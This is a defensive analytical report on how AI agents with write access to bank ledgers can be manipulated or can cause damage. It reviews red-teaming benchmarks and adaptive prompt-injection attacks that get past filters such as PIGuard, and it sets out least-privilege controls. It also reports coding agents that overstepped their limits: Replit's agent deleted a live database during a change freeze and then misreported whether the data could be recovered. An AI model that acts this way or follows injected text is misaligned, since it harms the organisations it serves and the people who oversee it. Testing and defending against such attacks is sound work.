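Changing a limit can disable a review that relies on it. If someone raises the repair agent's limit from €10,000 to €100,000, a later review that compares a €95,000 correction with the limit on record will find no breach. An agent should never have permission to change its own limits.

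A database's schema defines its tables, what each field may contain and which links between records are compulsory. Suppose an agent that prepares database changes for developers alters the amount field so that it holds only whole euros. A debit of €100.50 becomes €101, and the two matching credits of €50.25 become €50 each. The trial balance would reveal this change because debits would no longer equal credits. If the agent instead removed the rule that every posting must refer to an existing customer, the trial balance would not reveal it because the totals would stay the same, but the database would start accepting false entries that it used to reject.

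### A poisoned policy document or memory

An agent can make a ledger wrong without writing a false figure. Suppose it decides each month which borrowers are in default, using a policy that sets the threshold at 90 days of missed payments. An insider changes the threshold in the agent's copy of the policy to 120 days. If 400 loans of €20,000 are between 90 and 120 days late, the agent leaves €8 million of bad loans classed as healthy. The bank then sets aside too little money for losses and overstates its profit and capital in its reports. Double-entry checks don't catch the error because they compare debits with credits, and here neither was entered.

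A false note in the agent's memory would have the same effect and might be harder to find. Banks usually keep old versions of their policies, so an auditor can see who changed 90 to 120 and when, but they may not keep old versions of an agent's notes.

The consultancy Deloitte describes how an error could spread between agents. If an agent that checks customers' identities learns a false rule, agents that look for money laundering may use its conclusions and make wrong decisions too. Deloitte presents this as a possibility and cites no bank where it has happened. But it would not require an unusual arrangement, since compliance departments already rely on each other's customer ratings.

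Correcting the document only protects future decisions. The bank also has to find and redo every decision the agent made while the false rule was in force, so it needs to have recorded which version of the policy the agent used each time. An outdated policy left in the folder by mistake would require the same work.

### Mass deletion or overwriting

An agent that does database maintenance reads a request to delete a table of old test accounts. Someone has altered the request, and the table actually holds live customer transactions. The agent has permission to delete tables, and the database software doesn't require a second person to confirm. The bank will notice this scenario soonest, probably within minutes, because customers' balances disappear from the app.

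Overwriting records can be harder to notice than deleting them. If the agent replaces a few thousand old transactions with plausible false ones, nothing appears to be missing, and the bank's nightly backups start copying the false data. A bank that keeps 30 nightly copies and discovers the damage on the 31st day has no clean copy left among them.

Double-entry bookkeeping doesn't reliably detect this kind of tampering either. If an agent deletes the whole ledger, total debits and total credits are both zero, so they still balance. If it overwrites this month's ledger with last month's, the totals will agree because they agreed last month.

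### What double entry detects

| Scenario | Does double entry detect it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| False entry that balances | No | Debits and credits are equal |
| Changed payee or account record | No | The change posts nothing, and the later payment balances |
| Altered limit, interest rule or database structure | Rarely | Postings under a false rule balance, but some structural changes break the totals |
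| Poisoned policy or memory | No | Wrong decisions produce balanced entries, or none |
| Mass deletion or overwriting | Only if it leaves debits and credits unequal | Removing whole transactions leaves the totals equal |

Banks also check that the general ledger's single line for deposits equals the sum of all customer accounts, which catches some of what double entry misses. If an agent raises Weber's balance directly in the customer database, the general ledger still balances, but the two deposit figures no longer agree. The check misses the accomplice's €9,000 because the ledger software added it to both figures.

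As with Weber's misdirected €500, effective checks in the other cases would need outside records, such as the central bank's statement, the original price list or the loan contract.

### The argument about the database layer

One-sided deletions and structural changes happen in the database, below the ledger software's own checks. Liquibase's *Banks Focus on AI Models. Mythos‑Class Attackers Focus on Your Databases* (2026) argues that banks protect this layer poorly. It points to AI systems like Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which can find, combine and exploit software weaknesses without human help. According to Liquibase, banks have concentrated on controlling what models produce and which programs they may call, but an AI system's actions have lasting effects only when they are written to a database. Liquibase warns of "silent state corruption", meaning changes to limits, reference data, price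 tables or risk settings that look legitimate and pass basic checks. It wants banks to verify every database change before it takes effect and keep an unalterable record of it.

Liquibase sells software that does this, and its director of product marketing wrote the article. The article cites no case of a bank whose records an AI agent silently corrupted. Its only reference for the claim that agents can obscure the record of their own activity is to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. It also moves between two threats, an attacker's AI that breaks into a bank and a bank's own agent that someone has manipulated. A manipulated agent already has a login, so it doesn't need to exploit a software weakness.

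The outside support is weaker than it looks. Brilliance Security Magazine's *AI Raises the Stakes for Database Governance* quotes Chris Steffen, an analyst at Enterprise Management Associates, as saying that banks wrongly assume they can extend controls designed for people to autonomous agents. His wording almost matches a passage in Liquibase's own article, and CFOtech UK attributes nearly the same words to a Liquibase vice president. The overlap may simply come from a press release, but it means Steffen's endorsement doesn't count as a separate assessment. Underhill (2026), in *Banks Face a Growing AI Risk at the Database Layer*, calls Liquibase's staff "researchers" and adds a sensible list of controls, but no new evidence of the threat.

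Liquibase's *2026 State of Database Change Governance* reports that 96.5% of companies let AI interact with their live databases. This figure counts reading as interaction, and the 426 respondents came from Liquibase's own community and from all industries, so it does not measure how many banks let an agent change a ledger.

Supervisors provide better support because they have no database product to sell. The ECB (2024) ran a stress test on 109 of the euro area's largest banks, which it supervises, and examined 28 of them in more depth. In the scenario, all preventive measures had failed and a cyberattack had severely damaged the databases of each bank's core systems. The ECB found that banks had response and recovery plans, but that room for improvement remained. This test and the Bank of England's exercise show that two major supervisors considered corrupted data a serious danger. Neither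 exercise involved AI agents, though, and neither showed that banks put too much effort into models and too little into databases.

No one seems to have published a direct rebuttal of Liquibase. An article by GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, draws on Deloitte and focuses instead on software weaknesses, recommending that banks decide which matter most and repair them faster. This is good advice against an AI that breaks in, but it would do little against the €9,000 entry, which exploits no software flaw.

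Liquibase's remedy has a similar gap. The product it describes checks scripts that change a database, so it could well stop an agent from deleting a table or removing a compulsory link between records. But it wouldn't examine the repair agent's false correction, which arrives through the ledger software as one of thousands of ordinary postings. Even a control on every posting would have to check whether a payment of €9,000 had arrived, because the accounts are valid and the totals are equal. Liquibase is probably right that banks must control the point where changes are written, but it is harder to check that a change is true than to check that someone authorised it.

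### The fictitious trades at Société Générale

Before banks had AI agents, Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, used false records to hide positions that eventually lost the bank €4.9 billion. According to *Mission Green* (2008), the report by the bank's internal inspectors, he made large unauthorised bets on share indexes and entered 947 fictitious trades that appeared to cancel out their risk. When his manager checked the desk's net position, it appeared to be within its €125 million limit, but the real position reached €49 billion in January 2008.

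Kerviel also had to hide profits, because a large gain would have raised questions. He hid them with 115 pairs of fictitious trades. In one pair, he recorded buying 2,266,500 shares at €63 and selling the same number at €53. The share counts cancelled, so the bank's systems showed no new position, but the price difference created a false loss of €22.7 million. The inspectors also found at least nine false adjustments to the value of his trades.

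The inspectors found that many of the fictitious trades existed only in the trading system and never reached the accounts. Kerviel chose types of trade that the bank would confirm late or not at all, and cancelled the trades before anyone asked the other party to confirm them. The bank had no control specifically for cancelled or modified trades. Comparing the accounts with outside confirmations would not have found a trade he had already cancelled.

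The bank finally caught Kerviel because a file still contained trades he had cancelled. The back office sent the file to the finance department on 8 January 2008 for calculating how much capital the bank needed. It included eight fictitious trades, which by then listed an outside firm as the other party. Kerviel cancelled them the next day, but the calculation still used the file and produced an alarmingly high figure on the 15th. Staff questioned him for several days and didn't understand his answers. He then named a different firm as the other party. When a colleague arranged to contact that firm on Saturday the 19th, the bank learned that the trades were fictitious.

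The Kerviel case is relevant to banks that use agents because it shows that entries can offset each other and still conceal a disaster. As with the aixbt loss, explanations from the source of the problem were unreliable. The inspectors counted 39 alerts directly linked to the fraud. Staff had mostly followed their procedures, but they often accepted Kerviel's explanations, which he supported with seven forged emails.

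Kerviel's case differs from the manipulation of an agent in several ways. The €4.9 billion loss came from real bets that lost money when the bank closed them. The false records hid the bets, so the sum doesn't measure what false records can cost by themselves. Kerviel also worked in a trading system, which has different controls from a core ledger. For more than two years, he changed his methods so that he rarely dealt with the same control staff. Somebody who manipulates an agent through a single document can't answer follow-up questions for it, although an insider with continuing access might be able to.

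The main source is the bank's own account, parts of which others dispute. Mediapart reports that the bank received a €2.2 billion tax rebate on the loss, which French law allowed only if failings in the bank's own controls had not caused the loss. The bank therefore had a reason to play down such failings. This makes the inspectors' admissions about missing controls more convincing, but their conclusion that Kerviel's superiors didn't know about the scheme deserves more caution.

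### Databases deleted by coding agents

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's AI coding agent when it deleted a live database. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and told the agent not to proceed without his approval. Early coverage such as The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) reported the deletion as Lemkin's claim, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, then confirmed that the agent had deleted live data and called it unacceptable.

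The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the database by rolling it back to an earlier state. He recovered the data anyway. As The Stack points out, Replit's documentation already stated that a rollback includes database changes. A user who trusted the agent might have given up on recoverable data.

Masad's main remedy was to automatically separate development databases from live ones. This suggests that the freeze, like Bankr's block on Grok's replies, had depended on the agent itself, and that the agent's permissions still allowed the deletion.

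In a second case, in April 2026, a coding agent deleted a company's live database along with its backups. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, was using the agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent tried to fix a credential problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that the backups were on the same volume as the live database, that Railway required no confirmation, and that the agent's access token had much broader permissions than it needed. The deletion took nine seconds, and the outage that followed lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

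The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports "significant data loss" in a summary labelled "AI generated". The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* adds that the firm eventually recovered the data. It also advises some scepticism about the details, because part of the story comes from the chatbot's own account.

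Security companies have been quick to apply such cases to banks. Moss (2025), in *AI agents in financial services*, asks readers to imagine a similar deletion in a trading system or a "compliance ledger", and predicts that it would shake entire markets. Moss works for CyberArk, which sells controls on logins and permissions. Neither case supports so large a claim. The companies in both cases were small, and their agents were writing software with far more freedom than a bank should give to an agent near its ledger. No attacker was involved. The cases do show that an agent will sometimes use a destructive permission nobody meant it to use, so an attacker might need only slight manipulation to get the same result.

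A bank has some advantages over PocketOS in rebuilding its records. The central bank, other banks and the payment networks keep records of the payments they handled, and customers have statements. These sources do not include the bank's internal corrections, its interest settings or the reasons for its decisions, so the bank would have to recover those from its own copies. Time would be a bigger problem for a bank than for PocketOS. In a 30-hour outage, 5,000 items would pile up in the payment-repair agent's queue alone. If the bank restored a copy of the ledger from before the outage, it would have to re-enter every payment made since the copy was taken, including those that other banks had already treated as final.

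## Testing how easily an agent can be manipulated

An agent's permissions determine what an attacker could make it do, but they don't show how often an attempt would work. To measure this, a bank can attack its own agent in a copy of its systems and calculate the share of attempts that produce the harmful entry, called the attack success rate.

Published success rates for these attacks vary widely. In one test, none of 144 attacks succeeded against a model behind a filter, but 81 of 144 succeeded against the same model and filter once the attacker could learn from earlier attempts. A bank that sees only the first result could easily approve an agent it should reject.

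### Setting up the test

To test the payment-repair agent, the bank needs a sandbox, an isolated copy of the ledger software filled with invented customers. The agent should have the same tools and permissions as in live use. It must also be able to write to the database, because if a tool only returns a prepared reply, the testers can't tell whether the ledger would have rejected the posting. Nothing in the sandbox should connect to a payment network or the internet. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July were also supposed to be in an isolated test.

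Each attack needs a matching legitimate task. In Brandt's case, the testers could prepare two failed payments to Keller, one with an invoice showing Keller's real account number and one with an invoice showing a stranger's. An agent that refuses both has an attack success rate of zero, but if it always worked that way, staff would have to repair every item by hand.

The testers should check the database to judge whether an attack worked. If the stranger's number is in Keller's payee record afterwards, the attack succeeded, whatever the agent wrote about it. An agent may report that it declined a suspicious request after it has already made the change, and Replit's coding agent was wrong about whether Lemkin could recover his data. Some harms, such as reading a customer's address to a stranger, leave no trace in the database, so the testers also have to search the agent's messages.

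Testers restore the database to its starting state after each attempt to manipulate the agent. They repeat the attempts because a language model can respond differently to the same text. They also run everything with and without the control they are testing, since otherwise they may credit a filter with stopping attacks that would have failed anyway. The bank can later rerun the same cases with an authorisation gateway, a program that checks the agent's requests against fixed rules, or give them to the staff who will approve the agent's work.

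### FinVault's results

*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, January 2026) is the closest published test to this design. It has 31 scenarios built from real regulatory cases, including loan approvals, insurance claims and international remittances. Each scenario has a writable database, permission checks and an audit log. The scenarios contain 107 vulnerabilities, meaning specific ways an agent could break the rules, such as approving a loan above the limit. *FinVault* tests each vulnerability with eight attack techniques, for a total of 856 attacks, and also includes 107 legitimate requests.

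Most of the vulnerabilities are breaches of regulations (37) or fraudulent approvals (30). The rest involve bypassing permissions (19), leaking information (13) and evading audits (8). Financial and security specialists wrote the first attacks, a language model produced variations, and people checked them. The software scores each attack by examining the agent's tool requests, the changes to the database and the conversation.

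The researchers tested ten models without extra protection.

| Model | Average attack success | Success in the "payment" group | Vulnerabilities breached at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 41.1% | 86.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 42.3% | 36.6% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 34.8% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 35.6% | 41.1% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 27.1% | 21.4% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.6% | 17.9% | 55.1% |
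| Gemini-Flash-Preview | 23.6% | 31.2% | 53.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16.5% | 8.9% | 41.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.4% | 6.2% | 20.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | 8.9% | 26.2% |

These are old models by the standards of autumn 2026. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025. The differences between them still show that the choice of model can change the success rate of identical attacks more than sevenfold.

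The payment column has less to do with payments than its name suggests. It covers 112 attacks, of which 46 succeeded against each of the two Qwen models, 10 against Haiku and 7 against Sonnet. According to the paper's appendix, the four scenarios in this group are background checks on corporate accounts, corrections to credit reports, reviews of foreign-exchange settlement, and checks on how borrowers use their loans. The scenario about international remittances counts as "securities". The main text describes the groups differently, but the published percentages fit only the appendix's case counts. For example, Haiku's 11.5% in the compliance group is 22 of the 192 attacks listed in the appendix, and no whole number of successes out of the 160 attacks implied by the main text gives 11.5%.

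The grouping in the paper's appendix undermines its conclusion that insurance is the most vulnerable business. The insurance group contains supply-chain finance, wealth products, debt collection and trusts, while insurance claims are in the credit group. The overall averages don't depend on the grouping, so they are safer to use.

The remittance scenario is the closest to a bank's payment agent. Its five vulnerabilities include paying someone despite a sanctions match, much like the held payment, and splitting a transfer to avoid a reporting threshold, much like the thirty corrections of €9,500. In one published example, an agent with permission to split remittances divided a transfer of 1,000,000 into ten parts, and no control outside the model stopped it.

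However, the remittance tool in this scenario has a setting that overrides the sanctions check. A bank could leave that setting out, and then no text could persuade the agent to use it. FinVault's rates therefore come from models that had some permissions they should never have been given. The rates also give every success equal weight, so a leaked record counts as much as a payment to a sanctioned company.

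The rates have two other limits as a guide to how a repair agent would behave. FinVault's attackers write to the agent directly, as a customer or colleague would, whereas a repair agent mostly reads text in invoices and payment messages. Yang and colleagues also used the 107 legitimate requests to test separate filters, and published no score for how many the agents themselves completed. They partly attribute the Claude models' low rates to the models' habit of asking for clarification until they reached the ten-turn limit. This is safe, but an agent that also does it with legitimate requests will leave a lot of work undone.

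### Fewer successes, more weak points

On average, attacks succeeded less often against Claude Haiku 4.5 than against Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they breached a larger share of Haiku's vulnerabilities at least once (26.17%, compared with 20.56% for Sonnet). The rankings can differ because the average counts every successful attack, while the second measure counts each breached vulnerability once, no matter how many of the eight techniques worked on it.

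| | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, out of 856 | 57 | 63 |
| Vulnerabilities breached, out of 107 | 28 | 22 |
| Successful techniques per breached vulnerability | 2.0 | 2.9 |

Sonnet's failures were concentrated in fewer weak points than Haiku's, and on average nearly three of the eight techniques exposed each one. Most techniques did not expose Haiku's weak points.

An attacker who can try all eight techniques needs only one to work, so the number of breached vulnerabilities is usually more relevant to a bank. The average would matter more if the attacker had a single attempt. These two models differ by only six attacks and six vulnerabilities, so neither is clearly safer on either measure.

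The ranking also depends on the choice of techniques. Making requests gradually over several turns worked 15 times against Sonnet and 7 times against Haiku. Hiding a request in an encoding worked once against Sonnet and 9 times against Haiku. Without the gradual technique, 48 attempts would have succeeded against Sonnet and 50 against Haiku, and Sonnet would have had the best average in the table.

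### Guard models and false alarms

A guard model is a separate model that reads the text going to or from an agent and flags what looks like an attack. FinVault tested three guard models on the attacks and the legitimate requests.

| Guard model | Attacks it flagged | Legitimate requests it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 61.1% | 29.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 37.4% | 43.9% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 22.1% | 12.1% |

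Llama Guard 3 flagged a larger share of legitimate requests than of attacks, so a bank would have done better by flagging requests at random. Yang and colleagues call Llama Guard 4 the most practical choice, but its false alarms would be a serious problem for the repair agent. Suppose 4 of the day's 4,000 items are attacks. At FinVault's rates, the guard would miss one or two of them and flag about 1,195 legitimate items. If each false alarm took three minutes to review, staff would spend about 60 hours a day on them.

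The rates would differ on a bank's real payments, and the false alarm rate would probably be lower, because FinVault's legitimate requests come from sensitive tasks such as loan approvals. Meta also built the two Llama guards to recognise general kinds of harmful content. GPT-OSS-Safeguard had a policy written for financial risks, but it still missed nearly four in five attacks. Despite these limits, the test shows why a bank has to ask vendors for the false alarm rate as well as the share of attacks caught, since a filter that flags everything would catch 100% of attacks.

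### FraudBench and callers who adapt

Real fraudsters change their approach when a bank refuses them. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, August 2026) tests agents that serve customers in conversation. A second language model plays the fraudster and has a goal, some stolen information and instructions to keep trying. The agent has 17 tools, 698 internal policy documents and the accounts of 125 invented customers.

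In some of the attacks, the caller breaks only one rule, for instance by asking for a cash limit $10 above the maximum. Others depend on what the caller said earlier. A customer may normally move money between his own accounts, but in one scenario he has already admitted that the money is other people's wages. An agent that considers only his latest request will approve the transfer.

The benchmark defines two scores. Security is the share of attacks in which the agent avoids every prohibited action and handles the request correctly. Utility is the share of matching legitimate requests that it completes without an unnecessary refusal. The scores are separate so that an agent can't look excellent by refusing everybody. So far, Pai and Xian have published only security scores because they haven't yet run the legitimate requests.

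They tested four models on 107 attacks (the number matches FinVault's vulnerabilities by coincidence).

| Model | Security, all 107 attacks | Multi-step attacks handled safely, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 64.5% | 9 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 57.9% | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 53.3% | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 49.5% | 4 |

All four models did worst on scenarios involving money mules, people who pass criminal money through their accounts. They handled only one or two of the nine mule scenarios safely, compared with six to eight of the nine prompt injection scenarios. A bank that tested its agent only for prompt injection would miss this weakness.

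For these runs, the researchers gave the agents the relevant policy documents. When Gemini 3.6 Flash had to find the right document itself, its security fell from 64.5% to 51.0%. The lower figure is the better guide to how secure a deployed agent would be, because such an agent usually has to find the rule as well as apply it.

The scores are preliminary. Each model had one attempt per attack, and with 107 attempts, chance could move a score by about nine points either way. A language model, GPT-5.4 Nano, played the fraudster and judged the results by reading the transcripts. The planned check of the database wasn't yet in use, so an agent could sound cautious, make the transfer anyway and pass. An agent could also block the fraud but fail the scenario because it gave a colleague the wrong reason, so a security score of 64.5% doesn't mean that the other 35.5% of callers got what they wanted.

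Pai and Xian work for LeanMCP, which runs a gateway for AI traffic. Google Cloud supplied credits for the tests, and a Google model came first. A bank should wait for independent runs before relying on these results to choose a model, though neither connection discredits them.

The researchers avoided using heavily safety-trained models as the fraudster because such models often refuse to play the part, and an attack that never reaches the agent looks like a successful defence. For the same reason, they checked by hand that the fraudster made each attempt, and a bank should do the same.

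### AgentDojo and the case against fixed attacks

AgentDojo, introduced in 2024, is the standard test of indirect prompt injection. Its banking part simulates a personal assistant that acts for a bank customer. The user might ask the assistant to pay a bill stored in a file, where an attacker has planted text telling the assistant to send the attacker money. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) lists 11 tools, 16 user tasks and 9 attacker goals in the banking part. Pairing every task with every goal gives 144 cases.

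AgentDojo reports how many tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks, how many it completes under attack, and how often the attacker succeeds. The assistant it tests has only a customer's permissions, so these figures don't measure access to a core ledger. But its task of paying a bill from a document is similar to what the repair agent does when it looks for Keller's number in an invoice.

By 2025 some researchers considered such tests too easy. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) built a simple defence in which a language model rewrites each tool's output to remove anything suspicious. With GPT-4o as the agent, this defence cut attack success on AgentDojo to zero. The researchers attributed much of this result to weak attacks, many of which used rigid formats that a filter can easily recognise.

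To check, they attacked the same defence in stages on AgentDojo's workplace-messaging tasks. The standard attacks never succeeded. Disguising the false text as ordinary data brought the success rate to 12.5%, and using an attacker model that was given information about the defence and revised its text over ten rounds raised it to 30%. Against a rival defence, the success rate rose from 8% to 75.5% under the same treatment.

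A flawed test can also make an agent look much worse than it is. In some AgentDojo cases, the planted text overwrote information the agent needed, such as the amount of a bill, so the agent failed the user's task even if it ignored the attacker. Correcting this and some overly strict scoring raised the share of tasks GPT-4o completed under attack from 61% to 72%. In another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the software forced the attacker's tools on the agent. Without that, the attack success rate dropped from about 74% to 9%.

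### What AutoDojo found

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates adaptive attacks. A language model starts with known attacks and is given only the number of user tasks on which each one succeeded. It uses this to guess what kind of defence it faces and write a new version. It has six rounds to find attacks that work. It isn't shown the filter or the agent's reasoning, so an attacker needs no inside access. Someone who redirects payments to his own account can get similar feedback by counting the ones that arrive.

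One of the defences in the test was PIGuard, a filter that deletes sentences that look like injected instructions. These are the success rates on the 144 banking cases:

| Model | No filter, fixed attack | No filter, adaptive attack | PIGuard, fixed attack | PIGuard, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.9% | 67.4% | 0.0% | 56.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | 23.6% | 0.0% | 1.4% |
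| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 12.5% | 13.2% | 0.0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.9% | 10.4% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

PIGuard appears perfect against the fixed attack, but it reduced the adaptive attack's successes on GPT-4o-mini only from 97 to 81. The filter looks for text that resembles a command, and the adaptive attack avoids commands. In Ma and colleagues' example, the planted text looks like ordinary billing details, and the assistant pays the account it finds there. The attacker redirected Brandt's €8,400 in the same way.

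GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and the more recent models in the table were much more resistant. Most of that resistance comes from the models themselves, not from filters. No fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 even without a filter, so its score of zero with the PIGuard filter doesn't show that the filter works. The larger DeepSeek-v4-Pro also ran behind PIGuard, and 13.2% of the adaptive attacks on the banking tasks succeeded against it.

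The wording of the user's task also affected how often attacks succeeded. For GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard, across banking, messaging and travel, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user had specified everything, 31.1% where the agent had to take details from a document, and 54.2% where the document also determined what to do. The last group has only 24 cases, but the pattern is worrying for payment repair, where the agent's whole job is to find missing details in other people's documents.

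Two defences, CaMeL and ROPE, stopped every banking attack on all five models. They track where a value such as an account number came from and block the payment if the source isn't trusted, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. With CaMeL, DeepSeek-v4-Flash completed 6 of the 16 ordinary banking tasks, compared with 15 without it. With ROPE, it completed 13. Ma also led the development of ROPE, so others should repeat that result. Two AutoDojo researchers had helped to build PIGuard, which makes the filter's poor result more convincing.

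A real attacker could achieve higher success rates than AutoDojo reports, because AutoDojo required each attack to be new, even where an old one worked better. It ran each test once and gives no margins of error, so only large differences between rates deserve much weight.

Developers still publish low success rates for fixed attacks. In *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to learn from its own failures and report that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against it 1.26% of the time. They report a success rate below 20% for adaptive attacks, but on a different benchmark. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't show how much adaptive attacks raise the success rate, and it would be a mistake to quote the first figure alone.

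### How to read a result with no successes

Suppose the bank attacks its repair agent 20 times and every attempt fails. The true success rate could still be well above zero. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual approach is to find the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

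If a bank tries to manipulate an agent 20 times and fails every time, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true success rate is 13.9%. If the true rate were any higher, the bank would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing 20 failures in a row. For a large number of attempts *n*, the bound is close to 3/*n*.

| Attempts, all of them failures | Upper bound on the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
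| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even a 1% failure rate may be too high for an agent that strangers can reach cheaply. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). At two cents per attempt, as in the Bunq test, this would cost €2. Freysa, an agent guarding prize money, refused 481 messages. The formula would then have put its failure rate below 0.7% per message, but the next message succeeded.

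The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, which is often false even without a clever attacker. If testers write 20 attacks and make 15 slight variations of each, they have 300 attempts but perhaps only 20 separate ideas. When the agent resists one variation, it will probably resist the others for the same reason. The correct bound could then be closer to 14% than to 1%. Repeating one attack 300 times is worse, because it only measures how consistently the agent resists that attack.

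The assumption that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed doesn't hold for an attacker who adapts. Such an attacker uses each failure to choose the next attempt, so the chance of success tends to rise. Testing against a fixed list shows only how the agent handles attacks like those on the list, and an adaptive attacker is looking for a different kind.

In AutoDojo, PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini stopped all 144 fixed attacks on the banking tasks, so the formula gives an upper bound of 2.1% on the attack success rate. But adaptive attacks succeeded 56.3% of the time. Running the fixed attacks another thousand times would have lowered the bound and made it more misleading.

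Retraining the filter on the successful attacks would help only until someone ran the search again. Ma and colleagues point out that the attacker can always adapt to whatever defence the bank has installed. Developers also shouldn't see all of the bank's test attacks. If they fix the agent until it passes a list they know, a clean result may show only that it resists the attacks on that list. Pai and Xian recommend keeping part of the test hidden.

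The bank can still use the formula if it counts whole campaigns instead of single attempts. It could hire separate teams, give each the same budget of, say, 200 attempts, let them adapt their attacks freely, and record whether each team ever gets a false entry into the ledger. If 20 teams work independently and all fail, the upper bound is 13.9% per campaign. This figure comes closer to the risk the bank faces than a count of 4,000 failed attacks in a row, though it sounds much less impressive. It applies only to attackers with similar skill and budgets, and to the version of the agent they attacked. The bank has to repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the tools, because a change can remove a safeguard, as happened when Bankr's developers lost their block on Grok's replies in a rewrite.

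## Restricting what an agent can write

A bank can't prove through testing that attacks on its agent will never succeed, however many it tries. Removing a permission gives more certainty. If the repair agent has no way to delete a table, no invoice, forged note or poisoned procedure can make it delete one. Removing unneeded permissions follows the principle of least privilege, which is to give each user or program only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them.

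The bank first lists everything the agent can reach and removes any access the task doesn't need. It then gives the agent its own identity and short-lived credentials, lets it propose entries that a separate service checks and posts, and enforces the rules outside the model. If the bank builds the posting service before making the list, the agent may still have direct access to the database.

In comments to the Financial Stability Board, JPMorgan Chase listed agent identity, delegated authority and least-privilege access among the practices for a framework it is still building.

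### Listing what the agent can reach

The list has to cover everything the agent's login permits, including tools its developers never meant it to use. The Fintech Open Source Foundation (FINOS, 2026), whose members maintain a catalogue of AI risks and controls for financial firms, gives the example of a customer-service agent built to look up balances. Without proper restrictions, the agent might find the interface for making transfers and use that too. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database also had a token with excessive permissions.

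The bank can find such permissions without running the model. Testers use the agent's login to send requests directly to a copy of the ledger and record which ones the copy accepts.

FINOS's *Agent Authority Least Privilege Framework* recommends a table of every interface and data source each type of agent can use, with a business reason for each and a history of changes. For the repair agent, two more columns would be useful. The first would show what happens automatically after each write. For example, it would show that changing Keller's account number, which looks like a clerical correction, causes the payment software to send Brandt's €8,400. The second would show who can edit the material the agent reads, since anyone with access to the procedure folder can influence 4,000 items a day.

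Some agents also come with tools that the bank did not add. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) tested two runtimes, the programs that run an agent and carry out its requests, with an outside gateway for checking those requests. When the runtimes' built-in tools for commands, files and web access stayed on, the model used them to perform the sensitive action without going through the gateway.

### Removing what the task does not need

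Suppose the bank created the repair agent's login by copying a senior payments clerk's permissions. The agent can amend payee details and post corrections, as intended, but it can also change customers' phone numbers, release held payments, alter limits and run commands on the database. The agent needs none of these extra permissions to repair payments, so the bank can remove them without affecting its work.

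The two intended permissions are harder to deal with, and the invoice attack and the thirty corrections of €9,500 used only those. The bank can't remove them, but it can narrow them. To repair Brandt's payment, the agent needs an account number for that payment but doesn't need to change the payee record that Brandt will use next year. To place Weber's €500, it has to specify which customer should get the money, but not the amount or the account to debit.

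FINOS also recommends adjusting permissions to the context, such as the value of a transaction or the sensitivity of a customer. This is sensible if the context comes from records the agent can't change. If the agent decides that a customer is low-risk after reading an email, an attacker who wrote the email can influence the agent's permissions.

### A separate identity and short-lived credentials

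The agent needs a login that no person or other program uses. If it shares a clerk's login, for example, the ledger's log won't show which of them posted an entry, and the bank can't block the agent without also locking out the clerk.

A permanent password is risky because a thief can use it until somebody notices. FINOS recommends a credential broker, a service that issues credentials limited to one task and a short time. The repair agent might get a token that lasts five minutes and covers one item, so a thief who copied it could tamper with only one payment. With the permanent password, the thief could post corrections at the agent's normal rate, up to €40 million a day.

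The model doesn't need to see the token. In Kodathala's design, the agent refers to a credential by name, and the gateway inserts the real one after approving the request. Text that tricks the model into revealing everything it has read therefore can't expose the credential.

Identity also matters when one agent passes work to another. *Preparing for agentic AI*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, which sells tools for this purpose, recommends preserving the original source of each request and distinguishing actions prompted by a user from those prompted by another agent. The payment software could then detect that a well-formed request from the correspondence agent had started as an email, and ask the customer to confirm it.

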